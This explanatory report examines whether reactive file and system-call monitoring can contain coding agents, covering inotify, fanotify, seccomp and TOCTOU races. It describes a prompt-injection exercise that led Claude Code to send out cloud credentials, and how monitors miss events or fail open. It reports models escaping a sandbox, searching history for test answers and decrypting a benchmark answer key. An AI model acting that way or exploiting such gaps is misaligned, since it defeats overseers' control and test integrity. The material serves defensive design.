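# Whether after-the-fact monitoring can contain a capable coding agent

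## Coding agents, their effects, and where a check can stand

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself. A person gives it a task in ordinary words, and it reads and edits files, runs commands and uses the network until it finishes or needs an answer. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI all do this on a developer's own machine. These agents work faster than anyone can read along, so many operators run a second program that reports what the agent has done. Such a program is a reactive watcher, which detects an action after it has happened and can only respond to it. A blocking check runs before an action takes effect and can stop it.

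Whether after-the-fact monitoring can contain a capable coding agent depends on how an action gets from the model to the disk or network, and on what people can still do about it afterward.

### From a tool call to a system call

The model produces only text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, a developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the name and arguments filled in. An ordinary program outside the model, the agent program, carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then either calls another tool or gives its final answer.

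According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex CLI's shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, and starts a new process on the developer's machine. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls before replying to the user.

Suppose a user asks why a test fails, and the model writes a tool call that runs the tests. The agent program starts a shell, which starts the test program. None of these programs can access the disk or the network directly. They have to send requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A file changes, or data leaves the machine, when the kernel carries out the call. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* lists several hundred system calls, including those that start a program (`execve`), open a file (`openat`), read from it (`read`), connect to another machine (`connect`) and send data (`sendto`). Programs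 mostly make these calls through library functions, but they can also make them directly, so a check inside the library would miss some.

A single tool call can produce thousands of system calls. An observer who sees only the tool call can tell its purpose but not its content. If the call is "run the tests", for example, the observer can't see what the test files do. Monitoring the system calls reveals every file and connection, but only as paths, addresses and bytes, with no indication of why the agent wanted them.

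Checks near the top also have gaps. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested the three agents above and found that the access checks sit in individual tools, so when the file-editing tool blocks a write, the same write succeeds through the shell. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, put their check lower down, at the edge of a virtual machine that holds the whole agent. There, tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent wrote all arrive as the same file and network operations, so the check doesn't depend on which one the agent chose.

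A check on the shell's system calls cannot control two kinds of tools. When Claude uses web search or the hosted code runner, Anthropic's servers do the work, and the developer's kernel handles only the communication with Anthropic. Users can also connect separate tool servers (MCP servers, after the protocol they use). Codex CLI's sandbox, the restricted environment for its commands, covers only its own shell tool, as Bolin notes, so those servers have to enforce their own limits.

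### Effects, and which of them an operator can undo

An effect is a change or message that reaches something outside the agent's own temporary workspace, such as a saved file or a sent request. Hempel and colleagues define it similarly, as an outgoing operation that someone outside can observe once it goes through. Writing scratch files inside the agent's environment does not count, and neither does reading. An agent that opens a file of passwords has changed nothing outside itself, though it now has passwords it could send.

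Containment means keeping an agent's effects within set limits whatever the agent tries to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, lists three sources of trouble: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that does something nobody asked for, and an attacker who steers the agent through a file, a tool or the network. Containment has to hold in all three cases, without anyone knowing which one is under way. Hempel and colleagues use the word "confinement" for a related guarantee, that effects get out only through their monitor and only after the monitor releases them. They treat deciding which effects to release as a separate problem, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its user never wanted.

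An effect is irreversible when the operator can no longer undo it, which depends on the operator's preparations as well as on the action. An overwritten file can be restored only if there is a saved copy. A saved copy doesn't help once a secret has reached an outside party. If the secret is a password, the operator can and should cancel it, but whoever received it has already had a chance to use it.

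Hempel and colleagues draw the line earlier, treating every effect as irreversible once their monitor releases it. Their leading example shows why they do this even for a file in the user's own working directory, where the rule looks too strict. An agent sets up a project by following a web guide in which an attacker has planted an instruction. The agent writes a hook, a small script that runs automatically whenever someone commits code. Deleting that file undoes everything until the next commit, when the hook runs and tries to send a private key to the attacker. So an effect can be reversible only for a limited time, and the operator may not know when that time ends.

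Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's public API appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified the calls, and the researchers could not tell whether some of the actions were only simulated. Even at that low rate, a session of 300 tool calls would contain two or three irreversible ones, although coding sessions may well differ from the average.

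### Three moments for a check

A check can act either before an effect, while something holds the effect back, or after it. For example, when an agent reads a credentials file and then sends data to an outside host, the check can act while the data is being held or after it has been sent.

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an exercise on itself in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work from a colleague. The prompt included a request to read the file with the user's cloud credentials and send its contents, encoded, to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that work on the model's behaviour had little basis for stopping this, because they depend on the user's intent and the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

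A check *before* the effect can stop the agent from reading the credentials, so that it has none to send, or it can allow the read and refuse the connection to the outside host. Anthropic concluded that only limits like these, on which files the agent can reach and where its traffic can go, hold in such a case. With either limit in place, the credentials would not leave by that route even if the model went along with the trick in all 25 runs.

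A check *while the effect is held back* lets the agent carry on as if its request had gone out. The request waits at the boundary, the agent gets a stand-in reply, and a person or program reviews the whole sequence: the credentials file, the unfamiliar address, and whatever the agent did afterwards. If the reviewer rejects the request, the outside host receives nothing. The equivalent for file changes is staging, which keeps the change in a private copy until a person or program decides whether to apply it to the real files. Some actions cannot wait in this way. If the agent needs the true reply to continue, as when it fetches a web page, the monitor that Hempel and colleagues built needs a decision before it sends the request. The read in the example is similar, because an agent cannot work with the contents of a file it has not received.

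When a check runs *after* the effect, the data is already gone. The operator can stop the agent, cancel the credentials, look for signs of their use, and search the logs for other leaks. These steps can greatly reduce the damage, but they cannot undo the leak. They also depend on somebody noticing it. Anthropic points out that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into giving data away, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

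The example has two steps, however, and a watcher might report the first. On Linux, a watcher can use inotify or fanotify, two interfaces that report file activity, to learn that the agent has opened the credentials file. The report comes too late to stop the read, but it may come in time to stop the send. Containing an agent by watching it depends on gaps like this one, and their length varies greatly with how the agent chooses to do the job. If the agent reads the file in one tool call and sends the data in another, the model has to write a new request in between, which usually takes seconds. If a single script does both, the gap is the time between two system calls, which can be far less than a millisecond.

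### Supervision and containment in 2026

Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which Anthropic calls the blast radius. It says better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while each new ability or permission increases the blast radius. By May 2026, Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, which Anthropic would have refused out of hand to allow a year earlier.

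Anthropic describes two ways to limit the damage. One is to supervise what the agent does. Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network, and users approved about 93% of the prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention the more prompts they saw. It later handed many of these decisions to a classifier, a model that judges each command. The classifier misses roughly 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task.

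The other way is containment, which limits what the agent can do by restricting the files in its environment, the hosts it can reach and the credentials it holds. Anthropic advises building these limits first and steering the model's behaviour second, because any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail.

This distinction is not the same as the one between early and late checks. A permission prompt appears before the action, early enough for the person answering to refuse it, but it fails when that person is tired or deceived. A reactive watcher also depends on someone or something to judge whether the behaviour is bad, and it has the added disadvantage of acting late.

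Users have nonetheless moved towards later checks. In Anthropic's usage data, new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which it probably is, but it is also a switch from approving actions to stepping in once something has gone wrong. In the May account, Anthropic is more doubtful about this habit because it relies on the user noticing that the agent is going off track. That gets harder as the commands grow more ambitious and one person runs several agents.

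Coding agents are working for longer stretches, and people are running more of them at once. The median turn in Claude Code, the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's stop, lasted only about 45 seconds in early 2026, but the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex in the first half of 2026 and found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, in 30 hours. Zhang,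 Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a team of 1,000 agents working on that proof, too many for people to approve each step by hand.

According to Anthropic, stronger models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its staff have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt the answer key. These are anecdotes, and Anthropic gives no rate for them. They still matter for monitoring, because a monitor checks for signs that somebody listed in advance, and an agent that takes an unforeseen route may show none of them even if it isn't trying to hide.

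The strong question about watching is whether watching alone can contain the agent, and the weak one is whether it can contribute. It can contain the agent only if every effect outside the limits is either one the operator can undo or slow enough for the response to arrive first. To contribute, a watcher only needs to make some harm smaller, for instance by getting a stolen credential cancelled within a minute instead of a month. A watcher that stops 95 bad actions out of 100 contributes a lot, but it has not contained the agent if the other five sent out secrets.

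## What file watchers on Linux can and cannot report

Linux has two interfaces for monitoring file activity, inotify and fanotify. Inotify can only report activity, while fanotify can also make a program wait to open or read a file until another program allows or refuses the access. Both predate coding agents by more than a decade, and developers use them for jobs such as search indexes and virus scanners. A missed event is more serious for an operator supervising an agent than for a search index, which only shows a stale result until the next scan.

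### How inotify works

To watch files, a program first calls `inotify_init`, according to the Linux man page *inotify(7)*. The kernel creates a queue and returns a file descriptor, a number the program uses to refer to that queue. The program then calls `inotify_add_watch` once for each file or directory, giving the path and the kinds of event to report: opening, reading, writing, closing, creating, deleting, renaming, or changing metadata such as permissions. From then on, the kernel adds an event to the queue whenever any program performs one of the requested operations on a watched file. The watching program collects the events with an ordinary `read` call, which waits if the queue is empty.

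Suppose an agent edits `config.json` in a watched directory. The editing program opens the file, writes to it and closes it. The kernel carries out each of these requests and adds an event for it to the queue. An event contains the number of the watch, the kind of operation and the file's name within the directory, plus a number that links the two halves of a rename. It has no field for the file's content. To see what the agent wrote, the watcher has to open the file, and the old text is gone unless somebody kept a copy.

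A program that edits a file does not wait for the watcher. Once the kernel returns a result, the program goes on to its next operation, whether the watcher reads the event a microsecond later, a minute later or never. Andy Wingo, a programmer who tried to build a directory monitor from these events, describes the problem in wingolog's *correct or inotify* (2018) as a lack of back-pressure, meaning that a slow reader does not slow the writers down.

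### What inotify leaves out

Kerrisk drafted much of the inotify manual's list of limits while he was the manual's maintainer, after noticing "a very big gap" between knowing what the calls do and using them to monitor files reliably (Kerrisk, *Things I wish I'd known about Inotify*, 2014). The limits are documented, and they follow from what the interface is for rather than from bugs. They affect an index and a supervisor very differently.

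An inotify event does not identify the user or process that caused it. On a developer's machine, the text editor, the version-control program and the agent may all write to the same folder, so the watcher can report that `config.json` changed but not that the agent changed it. An operator therefore can't tell from the event which process to stop. The watcher also can't easily distinguish its own file accesses from those of other processes. Running the agent in its own container or virtual machine helps considerably, because the agent or something it started then makes nearly every change.

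A watch on a directory covers only the files directly inside it, so a program needs a separate watch for every subdirectory to monitor a whole project. Setting these up takes a while on a large tree, and the kernel limits how many watches each user can have. One reader of the wingolog post needed 35 seconds just to list the 1.5 million files in a home directory on a fast disk. In the example from Hempel and colleagues, where an agent writes a malicious commit hook, the script normally goes into a folder two levels below the top of the project, so a watch on the top folder alone would miss it.

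A watcher that adds watches as new folders appear can miss events. When a program creates a subdirectory, the watcher has to read the event and then add a watch for the new folder. By then the folder may already contain files and further folders, and the watcher gets no events for their creation. This happens in ordinary work, such as when an agent installs a software package and the installer quickly unpacks nested folders. The manual's remedy is to add the watch, scan the new folder immediately, and do the same for each folder inside it. The scan finds the files that are there now, but it can't show that one of them was read before the watch existed, or that another file was created and deleted.

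Inotify's other limits also matter more for reconstructing a file's history than for tracking its present state. If two events in a row are identical and the watcher has not yet read the first, the kernel keeps only one. A hundred writes to a log file may therefore appear as a single event, which is why the manual advises against counting events. This is enough for a program that updates an index, since it needs to know only that the file changed, but an investigator may want to know whether the agent read a customer database once or five hundred times, and inotify can't establish that.

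A file watcher on Linux permanently loses events when its queue overflows. The kernel limits the queue's length and drops any event that arrives while it is full. It always leaves an overflow event to mark the loss, but that event doesn't record which events were dropped or how many. The Linux man-pages advise programs to rebuild part or all of their picture of the files, which recovers the files' current state but not the history of changes. A system supervising a coding agent should probably treat an overflow as an alert in its own right, even though a large, harmless build can cause one.

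Some changes never produce an event. A program can map a file into its memory and then read or change the file through that memory, without a `write` call for each change, and inotify does not report this activity. The program normally has to open the file first, so inotify would still report the opening, and the watcher could compare the contents afterwards. Inotify also does not report changes that another machine makes on a network drive, or activity in the special directories `/proc` and `/sys`, through which the kernel presents information about itself. If someone mounts another filesystem on top of a watched directory, the watcher receives no event for the mount or for the files that now appear there.

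Even an event that arrives on time may lead the watcher to the wrong file. Inotify identifies a file by its name, and before the watcher acts on the event, another program may have deleted, renamed or replaced the file. Checks that do block can have a similar flaw, called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Inotify events also don't include full paths. Each event contains a watch number, and the watcher has to keep its own table matching numbers to paths. Renaming a single folder can make many entries in that table wrong at once.

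A rename produces two events, one for the old name and one for the new. Events from other programs can arrive between them, and if the file has moved out of the watched area, the second event never arrives. The manual calls matching the pair "inherently racy".

After a day of trying, Wingo concluded that nobody can build a correct monitor for a directory tree with inotify. His arguments about lost events and stale names are sound, but his third argument seems to be mistaken. According to the manual, a single inotify instance can hold many watches and delivers their events in order. Wingo assumes that each subdirectory needs its own instance, so that the order of events across subdirectories is lost.

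Helge Bahmann replied under the wingolog post that Wingo expected the wrong thing from inotify. In his view, inotify exists to help a program catch up with the current state of a set of files. The program can sleep until an event arrives, then look at the affected files again. Bahmann recommended tracing processes instead to get an ordered record of activity, since there are far fewer processes than files. An operator supervising an agent usually wants such a record, so this advice applies to them more than to most inotify users.

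### How fanotify differs

Fanotify removes two of these problems. According to the Linux man page *fanotify(7)*, each event includes the ID of the process that caused it. In the basic mode, the event also includes an open file descriptor for the file, so the watcher can inspect the right file even after a rename.

The process number does not reliably identify a process. An agent's shell starts many commands that last a fraction of a second, so a process may have ended before the watcher reads the event, and the kernel can later reuse its number. Fanotify can supply a more dependable handle that refers to one particular process. Until recently, it returned no handle if the process had ended and the kernel had cleaned up after it, which kept the watcher from finding out more about the process. The change log in the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/fs/notify, branch v7.3-rc1* (2026) includes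 a fix for this, which Linus Torvalds merged in June 2026 for Linux 7.2.

Fanotify has two types of event. *Notification events* work much like inotify's. The kernel sends them after the operation has happened, and they share most of inotify's limits. The kernel may merge consecutive events for the same file from the same process, it drops events when the queue is full, and it doesn't report changes made through mapped memory. Before Linux 5.13, the queue held 16,384 events unless the watcher requested an unlimited one. An agent searching a large project can access more files than that in a few seconds, so a watcher that falls behind could lose events during routine work.

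*Permission events* make the accessing program wait. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel queues a permission event and holds the program inside its system call. The listener, the program that reads the queue, can examine the file through the descriptor before it writes back an answer. The call goes through if the listener allows it and fails with an error if the listener denies it. The kernel does not merge permission events, so every request gets its own answer. A listener that uses these events is a blocking check, though it uses the same interface as the reactive watchers.

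Only a few operations have a permission event. The table below draws on two Linux man pages, *fanotify_mark(2)* and the newest edition of the overview, *fanotify(7)* (2026). Goldstein's *fanotify* (2025) documents the most recent permission event, which arrived with Linux 6.14.

| Operation | Can a listener refuse it? | Notification afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file or directory | Yes (`FAN_OPEN_PERM`) | Yes |
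| Open a program file to run it | Yes (`FAN_OPEN_EXEC_PERM`, since Linux 5.0) | Yes |
| Read a file | Yes (`FAN_ACCESS_PERM` or `FAN_PRE_ACCESS`) | Yes |
| Write to a file | Only through `FAN_PRE_ACCESS`, since Linux 6.14 | Yes |
| Create, delete, rename or move | No | Yes, since Linux 5.1 |
| Change permissions, owner or other metadata | No | Yes, since Linux 5.1 |
| Close a file | No | Yes |
| Attach or detach a mount | No | Yes |

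The fifth row matters most for a coding agent. A fanotify listener can block an agent from opening a file, but not from deleting one. It receives the deletion event only afterwards, as an inotify watcher would. Some of the kernel's access-control hooks can block deletion.

The kernel sends `FAN_PRE_ACCESS` before a program reads or writes part of a file, and the event gives the position and length of that part but not the data. A listener could therefore refuse a write, but it would have to decide without seeing the new text. Goldstein's *fanotify* commit added the event for hierarchical storage, where a file's content stays on slower storage until somebody first reads the file and a program fetches it. Goldstein (2025), in *fanotify*, proposed a separate event for writes in March 2025, but neither the 2026 manual nor the kernel's change log up to August 2026 contains it.

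In practice, people who use permission events use the one for opening files. Jan Kara, who maintains this part of the kernel, remarks in the change log of the Linux kernel (2026) that nobody uses `FAN_ACCESS_PERM`, the older event for reading. Checking every read would have added a lot of overhead when the event first appeared. Since Goldstein's *fsnotify* commit, the kernel raises `FAN_ACCESS_PERM` only if some permission listener was already present when the program opened the file, so an operator who relies on it should start the listener before the agent.

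A good time to stop an agent from reading a secret is when it tries to open the file. In Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials, a listener could have refused to let the agent's processes open the file. The open event is too coarse to protect a project file that the agent may read but should not change, because the event record doesn't show whether the file is being opened for reading or writing. Ordinary file permissions handle that case better. Neither interface reports network connections, so neither could have stopped the agent from sending the credentials.

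The kernel raises the event for running a program only when a program file runs directly, not when an interpreter such as Python or the shell reads a script. Coding agents run scripts all the time. In those cases the event identifies the interpreter, and the script appears only as another opened file.

An operator may want both types of event, for example to refuse access to credentials and to log deletions. As of release 6.10 of the manual, that takes two listening groups. To receive events for creating, deleting and moving files, a group must identify files by handles instead of open descriptors, and such a group cannot use the permission events for opening and reading.

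### What happens when the listener stops

A listener is an ordinary program that can crash, run out of memory or restart for an update. When its last descriptor for the queue closes, according to the Linux man-pages, "outstanding permission events will be set to allowed." The kernel then releases the whole group, so later accesses go through without a permission request. Engineers call this failing open. A check that fails closed would block access until the listener was running again.

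The kernel developers let the waiting requests finish to fix a deadlock. Paris, in *fanotify*, describes how a program waiting for an answer held a lock that the listener needed in order to shut down, so neither could proceed. Granting every outstanding request released the lock, though denying them would presumably have released it too. Allowing the requests makes sense for a virus scanner, since few people would want a scanner crash to make every other program on the machine fail. It makes much less sense for a listener meant to keep an agent away from a private key.

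Jirdeh has proposed two changes to the rule. A *fanotify* patch from June 2025 would have let a listener set in advance whether the kernel allows or denies its pending requests when it closes. A separate *fanotify* series on restartable events would return unanswered requests to the queue so that a restarted listener can handle them, though the code in a later version still allows them if the whole group shuts down. Neither change appears in the Linux kernel log up to August 2026.

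A listener can also stay open but stop answering, which leaves requests waiting. Kara (2019), in *fanotify*, explained that this could leave many processes stuck until a hard reboot, and proposed letting signals interrupt the wait. In a July 2026 bug report in the Linux kernel log, a signal interrupts such a wait, so a stuck program can now be interrupted. In September 2025 Miklos Szeredi added a watchdog that prints a warning when a listener has read a request but not answered it within a set time. The watchdog is off by default and doesn't answer for the listener. Szeredi wrote in the Linux kernel's *fanotify* history that antivirus programs "time and again" lock up because handling one request triggers another.

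People quickly notice the disruption from a frozen listener, but a listener that has exited may leave no visible sign because everything still works. An operator can have another program stop the agent when the listener exits, but that program also reacts after the fact, so the agent can keep opening files until it responds. Limits that don't depend on a running program, such as file permissions or keeping credentials off the machine, avoid this problem. A listener should at least run under an account whose processes the agent cannot stop.

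The kernel's side of the check can also fail. In April 2026 developers fixed a bug that could make the kernel skip a permission check, and in August they fixed another that could silently lose fanotify and inotify notifications. Both fixes are in the Linux kernel log. An operator who depends on either interface has to keep the kernel up to date.

### Marking a whole mount or filesystem

A fanotify mark, the equivalent of an inotify watch, doesn't cover subdirectories when placed on a directory, so it has the same race when new ones appear. Fanotify can also mark a whole *mount* (a place in the directory tree where a filesystem is attached) or a whole *filesystem*, wherever it is attached. The Linux man-pages describe both as free of this race.

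A mark on the mount removes this gap because it covers a new folder, including its first file, from the moment the folder exists. When only individual directories are marked, a new folder is unwatched until the watcher adds a mark for it. With the mount marked, the kernel queues events even if the watcher is asleep the whole time, as long as the queue has room.

A watcher that marks a mount gets events only for accesses through that mount. The same files may also be reachable through another mount, because Linux lets an administrator attach part of a filesystem at a second place (a bind mount). Events triggered through the other mount "will pass unnoticed," according to the manual. The manual lists this as a bug as of Linux 3.17, and the entry is still in the February 2026 edition.

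Coding agents often run in containers, and a container often gets its project folder through a bind mount. A watcher on the host that marks only the host's own mount would not report what the agent does to those files from inside the container. Marking the filesystem instead, which Linux has supported since version 4.20, covers accesses from any mount.

Filesystem marks can also report when files are created or moved or their metadata changes, which mount marks cannot do, according to the Linux man-pages. An operator who wants a complete list of new and deleted files without the race therefore needs a filesystem mark. According to the same manual, both kinds of mark require the administrative capability `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which gives a program very broad power over the machine, so there is one more reason to keep the watcher out of the agent's reach.

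A marked filesystem produces events for every program that uses it, including the operator's own, and the more events there are, the sooner a slow watcher's queue overflows. Fanotify lets a watcher exclude particular files or directories from the mark, which helps if the operator knows beforehand which ones don't matter. With a coding agent that is often hard to know, because the folders of downloaded packages that produce most of the noise also contain code the agent runs.

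### Which jobs each interface suits

Inotify suits programs that reread files after they change, such as a search index or a program that reloads its settings. These programs can treat an event as a hint to scan the file, and rebuild everything if the event queue overflows. They don't require administrative rights or information about who made the change. For a person working alongside an agent, inotify is good enough to refresh an on-screen list of changed files, but it shouldn't be the only record of what the agent did.

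Caching works with either interface. The fanotify manual describes a file cache that discards its copy when the first write event arrives, ignores further writes until the program closes the file, and then updates. Merging the write events doesn't affect this cache, since it discards its copy at the first one.

Permission events are best suited to virus scanning. Goldstein, in the *fsnotify* commit, describes their typical user as anti-malware software that watches a whole mount. When a program asks to open a file, the scanner examines the content and denies the request if it finds malware. The decision depends only on the file, which the scanner can read through the open descriptor. Judging an agent is harder, because the same file can be fine to open during one task and suspicious during another, and the event contains no information about the task. Fanotify is therefore more useful for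 enforcing fixed rules, such as a short list of files the agent may never open, than for judging what the agent is trying to do.

For an audit, fanotify with a filesystem mark is better than inotify because it identifies processes and covers new folders immediately. The kernel's audit system can also log the answers to fanotify's permission requests, so refusals leave a record. Notifications can still be missing because of queue overflow or file access through mapped memory, and merged events can hide how often something happened. An entry in a log of these notifications is therefore good evidence that a process touched a file, but the lack of an entry is much weaker evidence that no process did.

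## When the thing checked is not the thing used

A fanotify permission event stops a program before it opens a file, so the listener can answer in time. But even a timely check can fail if it examines one thing and the program then uses another. Programmers call this flaw time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. MITRE's *CWE-367*, the entry for it in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that checks a resource's state before using it, when that state can change in between and invalidate the result.

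In this flaw, a check looks up a name, finds object A and approves it. Something then changes the name to refer to object B. The operation looks up the name again and acts on B, which nobody checked. The name might be a file path, a web hostname or the address of text in memory. In a variant, the name still refers to the same object, but the object's content changes.

A check has to run early to stop an irreversible effect, but running early is not enough. A blocking check avoids the delay of a reactive watcher, but there can still be a gap between when it reads a request and when the kernel carries the request out.

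*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger's 1996 study of Unix programs, gives two conditions that must hold before anyone can exploit the flaw. An operation must rely on what an earlier one found, with an interval between the two, and somebody untrusted must be able to change what was found during that interval. If a program checks a file in a folder that only trusted users can change, the interval exists but does no harm.

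A coding agent can change nearly everything in its workspace, because editing those files is its job. Whoever writes a check for the workspace therefore can't assume that a filename will still refer to the same file after the check. They have to eliminate the interval between checking the file and using it. This matters even if the agent has no bad intentions, since a build running in the background may replace the file during that interval.

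File paths are especially exposed, because the kernel looks up every folder in a path afresh each time a program uses it. Let W(x) mean that some untrusted user can change what the name x refers to during the interval. If a path p has the parts p₁ to pₖ, which are its folders and then the file itself, Bishop and Dilger prove that

W(p) = W(p₁) ∨ … ∨ W(pₖ)

where ∨ means "or". A single folder that the agent can swap is enough to make the whole path unreliable. A symbolic link, a small file that redirects the kernel to another path, adds every folder on that other path to the formula. Bishop and Dilger also show that the general problem of detecting these flaws is unsolvable, so an operator can't expect a scanner to find all of them in an agent's tools.

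### What a seccomp filter can check

Linux's seccomp feature restricts which system calls a program can make. In its ordinary form, a program installs a filter, and the kernel runs it at the start of every system call the program makes. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, and its return value determines whether the kernel carries out the call, returns an error or kills the program, among other options. Child processes inherit the filter, so it also covers whatever the agent's shell starts.

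Some arguments are plain numbers, such as the flags that tell the kernel whether to open a file for reading or writing. Others are pointers, which are addresses in the program's memory. When a program calls `openat` to open a file, it stores the path in its own memory and passes the kernel the address. A seccomp filter gets the address too, but can't read the path stored there. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this restriction prevents the TOCTOU flaws common in other tools that intercept system calls. A filter checks only numbers that the kernel has already taken from the program, and the program can't change them afterwards.

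In exchange, the filter has very little information. It can refuse every `openat` call, or those with certain flags, but it can't distinguish a file of cloud credentials from a README, because programs pass the path by pointer. They pass the destination of a network connection the same way, so a filter can block connections altogether but can't allow just one host. According to the Linux kernel documentation, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but one tool for people who build sandboxes.

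A related problem arises on processors that support more than one convention for making system calls, because the same number can refer to a different call in each. A filter that checks the number but not the convention may approve one call while the kernel carries out another, so the filter needs to check both.

### Why a paused system call can still change

Developers who wanted to inspect paths and addresses needed something that could read the program's memory. Linux 5.0 added a way to do this, seccomp user-space notification, in which the filter passes selected calls to a separate program, the supervisor. The program under supervision is the target. The Linux manual pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the exchange, which works as follows if the target is a command that an agent has started:

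1. The target installs a filter that picks out certain calls, for example `openat`, and the supervisor obtains a file descriptor on which it will receive notifications.
2. When a thread of the target makes one of these calls, the kernel puts that thread to sleep and does not carry out the call.
3. The supervisor reads the notification, which contains the thread's ID, the call and its arguments, and a cookie, a number unique to this notification.
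4. Since the path argument is only an address, the supervisor opens the target's memory and reads the path from there.
5. The supervisor answers. It can make up a result, either success or an error, which the kernel returns to the target without running the call. Since Linux 5.5 it can also tell the kernel to continue, which means running the call as the target made it.

This looks like an ideal blocking check for a coding agent. It can cover deletions and network connections, which fanotify's permission events can't. It also fails closed. If the supervisor exits, any call it would have checked returns an error, whereas the kernel lets file accesses through when a fanotify listener exits.

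Yet according to the same manual, the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy". If the supervisor answers "continue", the kernel reads the path from the target's memory itself, after the supervisor has already read it. Only the thread that made the call is asleep, so the program's other threads, or another process that shares the memory, can change the path between the two reads. The kernel may then open a different path from the one the supervisor approved.

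So a supervisor should continue a call only if some other mechanism, or the kernel's normal rules, would block it if the arguments changed to something unsafe. The designers intended notifications for a different purpose, which was to let a privileged program do things that the target isn't allowed to do. A typical supervisor is a container manager. When a program in a container asks to attach a disk but lacks permission, the manager can attach the disk for it. If the program asks for something it could do anyway, the manager can safely answer "continue", because the kernel still applies its usual restrictions.

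The manual's rule is broader than the reason behind it. If the supervisor returns an error, the kernel never runs the call, so the refusal holds. The supervisor can also perform an approved action itself. But it can't safely approve a call based on text in the target's memory and then let the kernel read that text again.

The supervisor can also read the wrong data. The target may exit after sending a request, and the kernel may give its thread ID to an unrelated program, whose memory the supervisor then reads. Or a signal may interrupt the target's call, and the target may then reuse the memory that held the path. To guard against both, the supervisor uses the cookie to check with the kernel that the notification is still valid, once after opening the target's memory and again after each read, before using the data. A thread ID, like a path, can come to refer to something else, but the kernel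 never reuses a cookie for the same filter.

System-call wrappers, which intercept a program's calls to check them before the kernel acts, had this weakness long before agents existed. Robert Watson's research, summarised in his Light Blue Touchpaper post *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), showed that it could be exploited in practice in several wrapper products. Watson concluded that such wrappers are a bad idea unless developers rewrite the operating system to pass messages. The kernel would then receive each request as a separate copy, which the sender could no longer change. His other remedy was to put the checks into the kernel, using frameworks such as Linux Security Modules.

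### Acting on a copy

Shortening the interval is easy and makes an attack harder, but MITRE warns that it "will not fix the problem". An automated agent can repeat an operation thousands of times, so a gap that rarely matters in a single attempt may still matter over a long session. Rechecking the resource after the use, which MITRE also lists, can reveal that something went wrong, but only after the operation has happened, as with any reactive watcher.

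One repair is to copy the arguments, check the copy, and then act on the copy. Kernels do this with system calls. According to course notes from the University of Washington, a kernel has to copy a call's arguments before checking them, because the user's program could otherwise change them after the check.

The Linux kernel documentation similarly advises seccomp supervisors to copy all the arguments into their own memory before making any decision. This advice is sound but incomplete, because if a supervisor copies a path, approves it and then answers "continue", the kernel uses the original path rather than the copy that the supervisor checked.

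*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) applies the repair in full. It describes a sandbox for commands that agents run, which relies on seccomp notification for some of its decisions despite the manual's warning. When a command tries to connect to a server, the supervisor duplicates the command's socket, which is its endpoint for the connection, into its own process. The supervisor copies the destination address once, checks the copy against the list of allowed destinations, and makes the connection itself using that copy. The command gets the connection because both processes hold the same socket. Another thread can still rewrite the address in the command's memory, but nothing will read it again, because the supervisor never lets the original call continue.

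Performing calls this way adds time. In Wang and Zheng's test, a small message and its reply took 20 microseconds without Sandlock and 55 with it. A call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second, so an agent's user would not notice the delay.

Host names need the same care as memory addresses, because a domain's owner can point its name at a new machine at any time. Sandlock looks up each allowed host name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps using the addresses it found, so a later change can't redirect a connection. However, a long session could presumably lose access to a service that moves to a new address.

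It is harder for Sandlock to start a program on another process's behalf, because the `execve` call replaces the process that makes it. Sandlock therefore lets the original call continue, but before reading the arguments, it freezes every thread and process that could write to the same memory. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call. Wang and Zheng still don't treat the arguments as a security boundary, because code can rename a forbidden tool or include its own version. They use the arguments to detect when the agent's work enters a new phase, such as the move from installing packages to running untrusted code, and then tighten the other limits.

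For file permissions, Sandlock mostly avoids the problem. It leaves path rules to Landlock, which enforces them in the kernel, and doesn't pass path strings to the program that makes runtime decisions. Where it can't check something without a race, it denies the operation.

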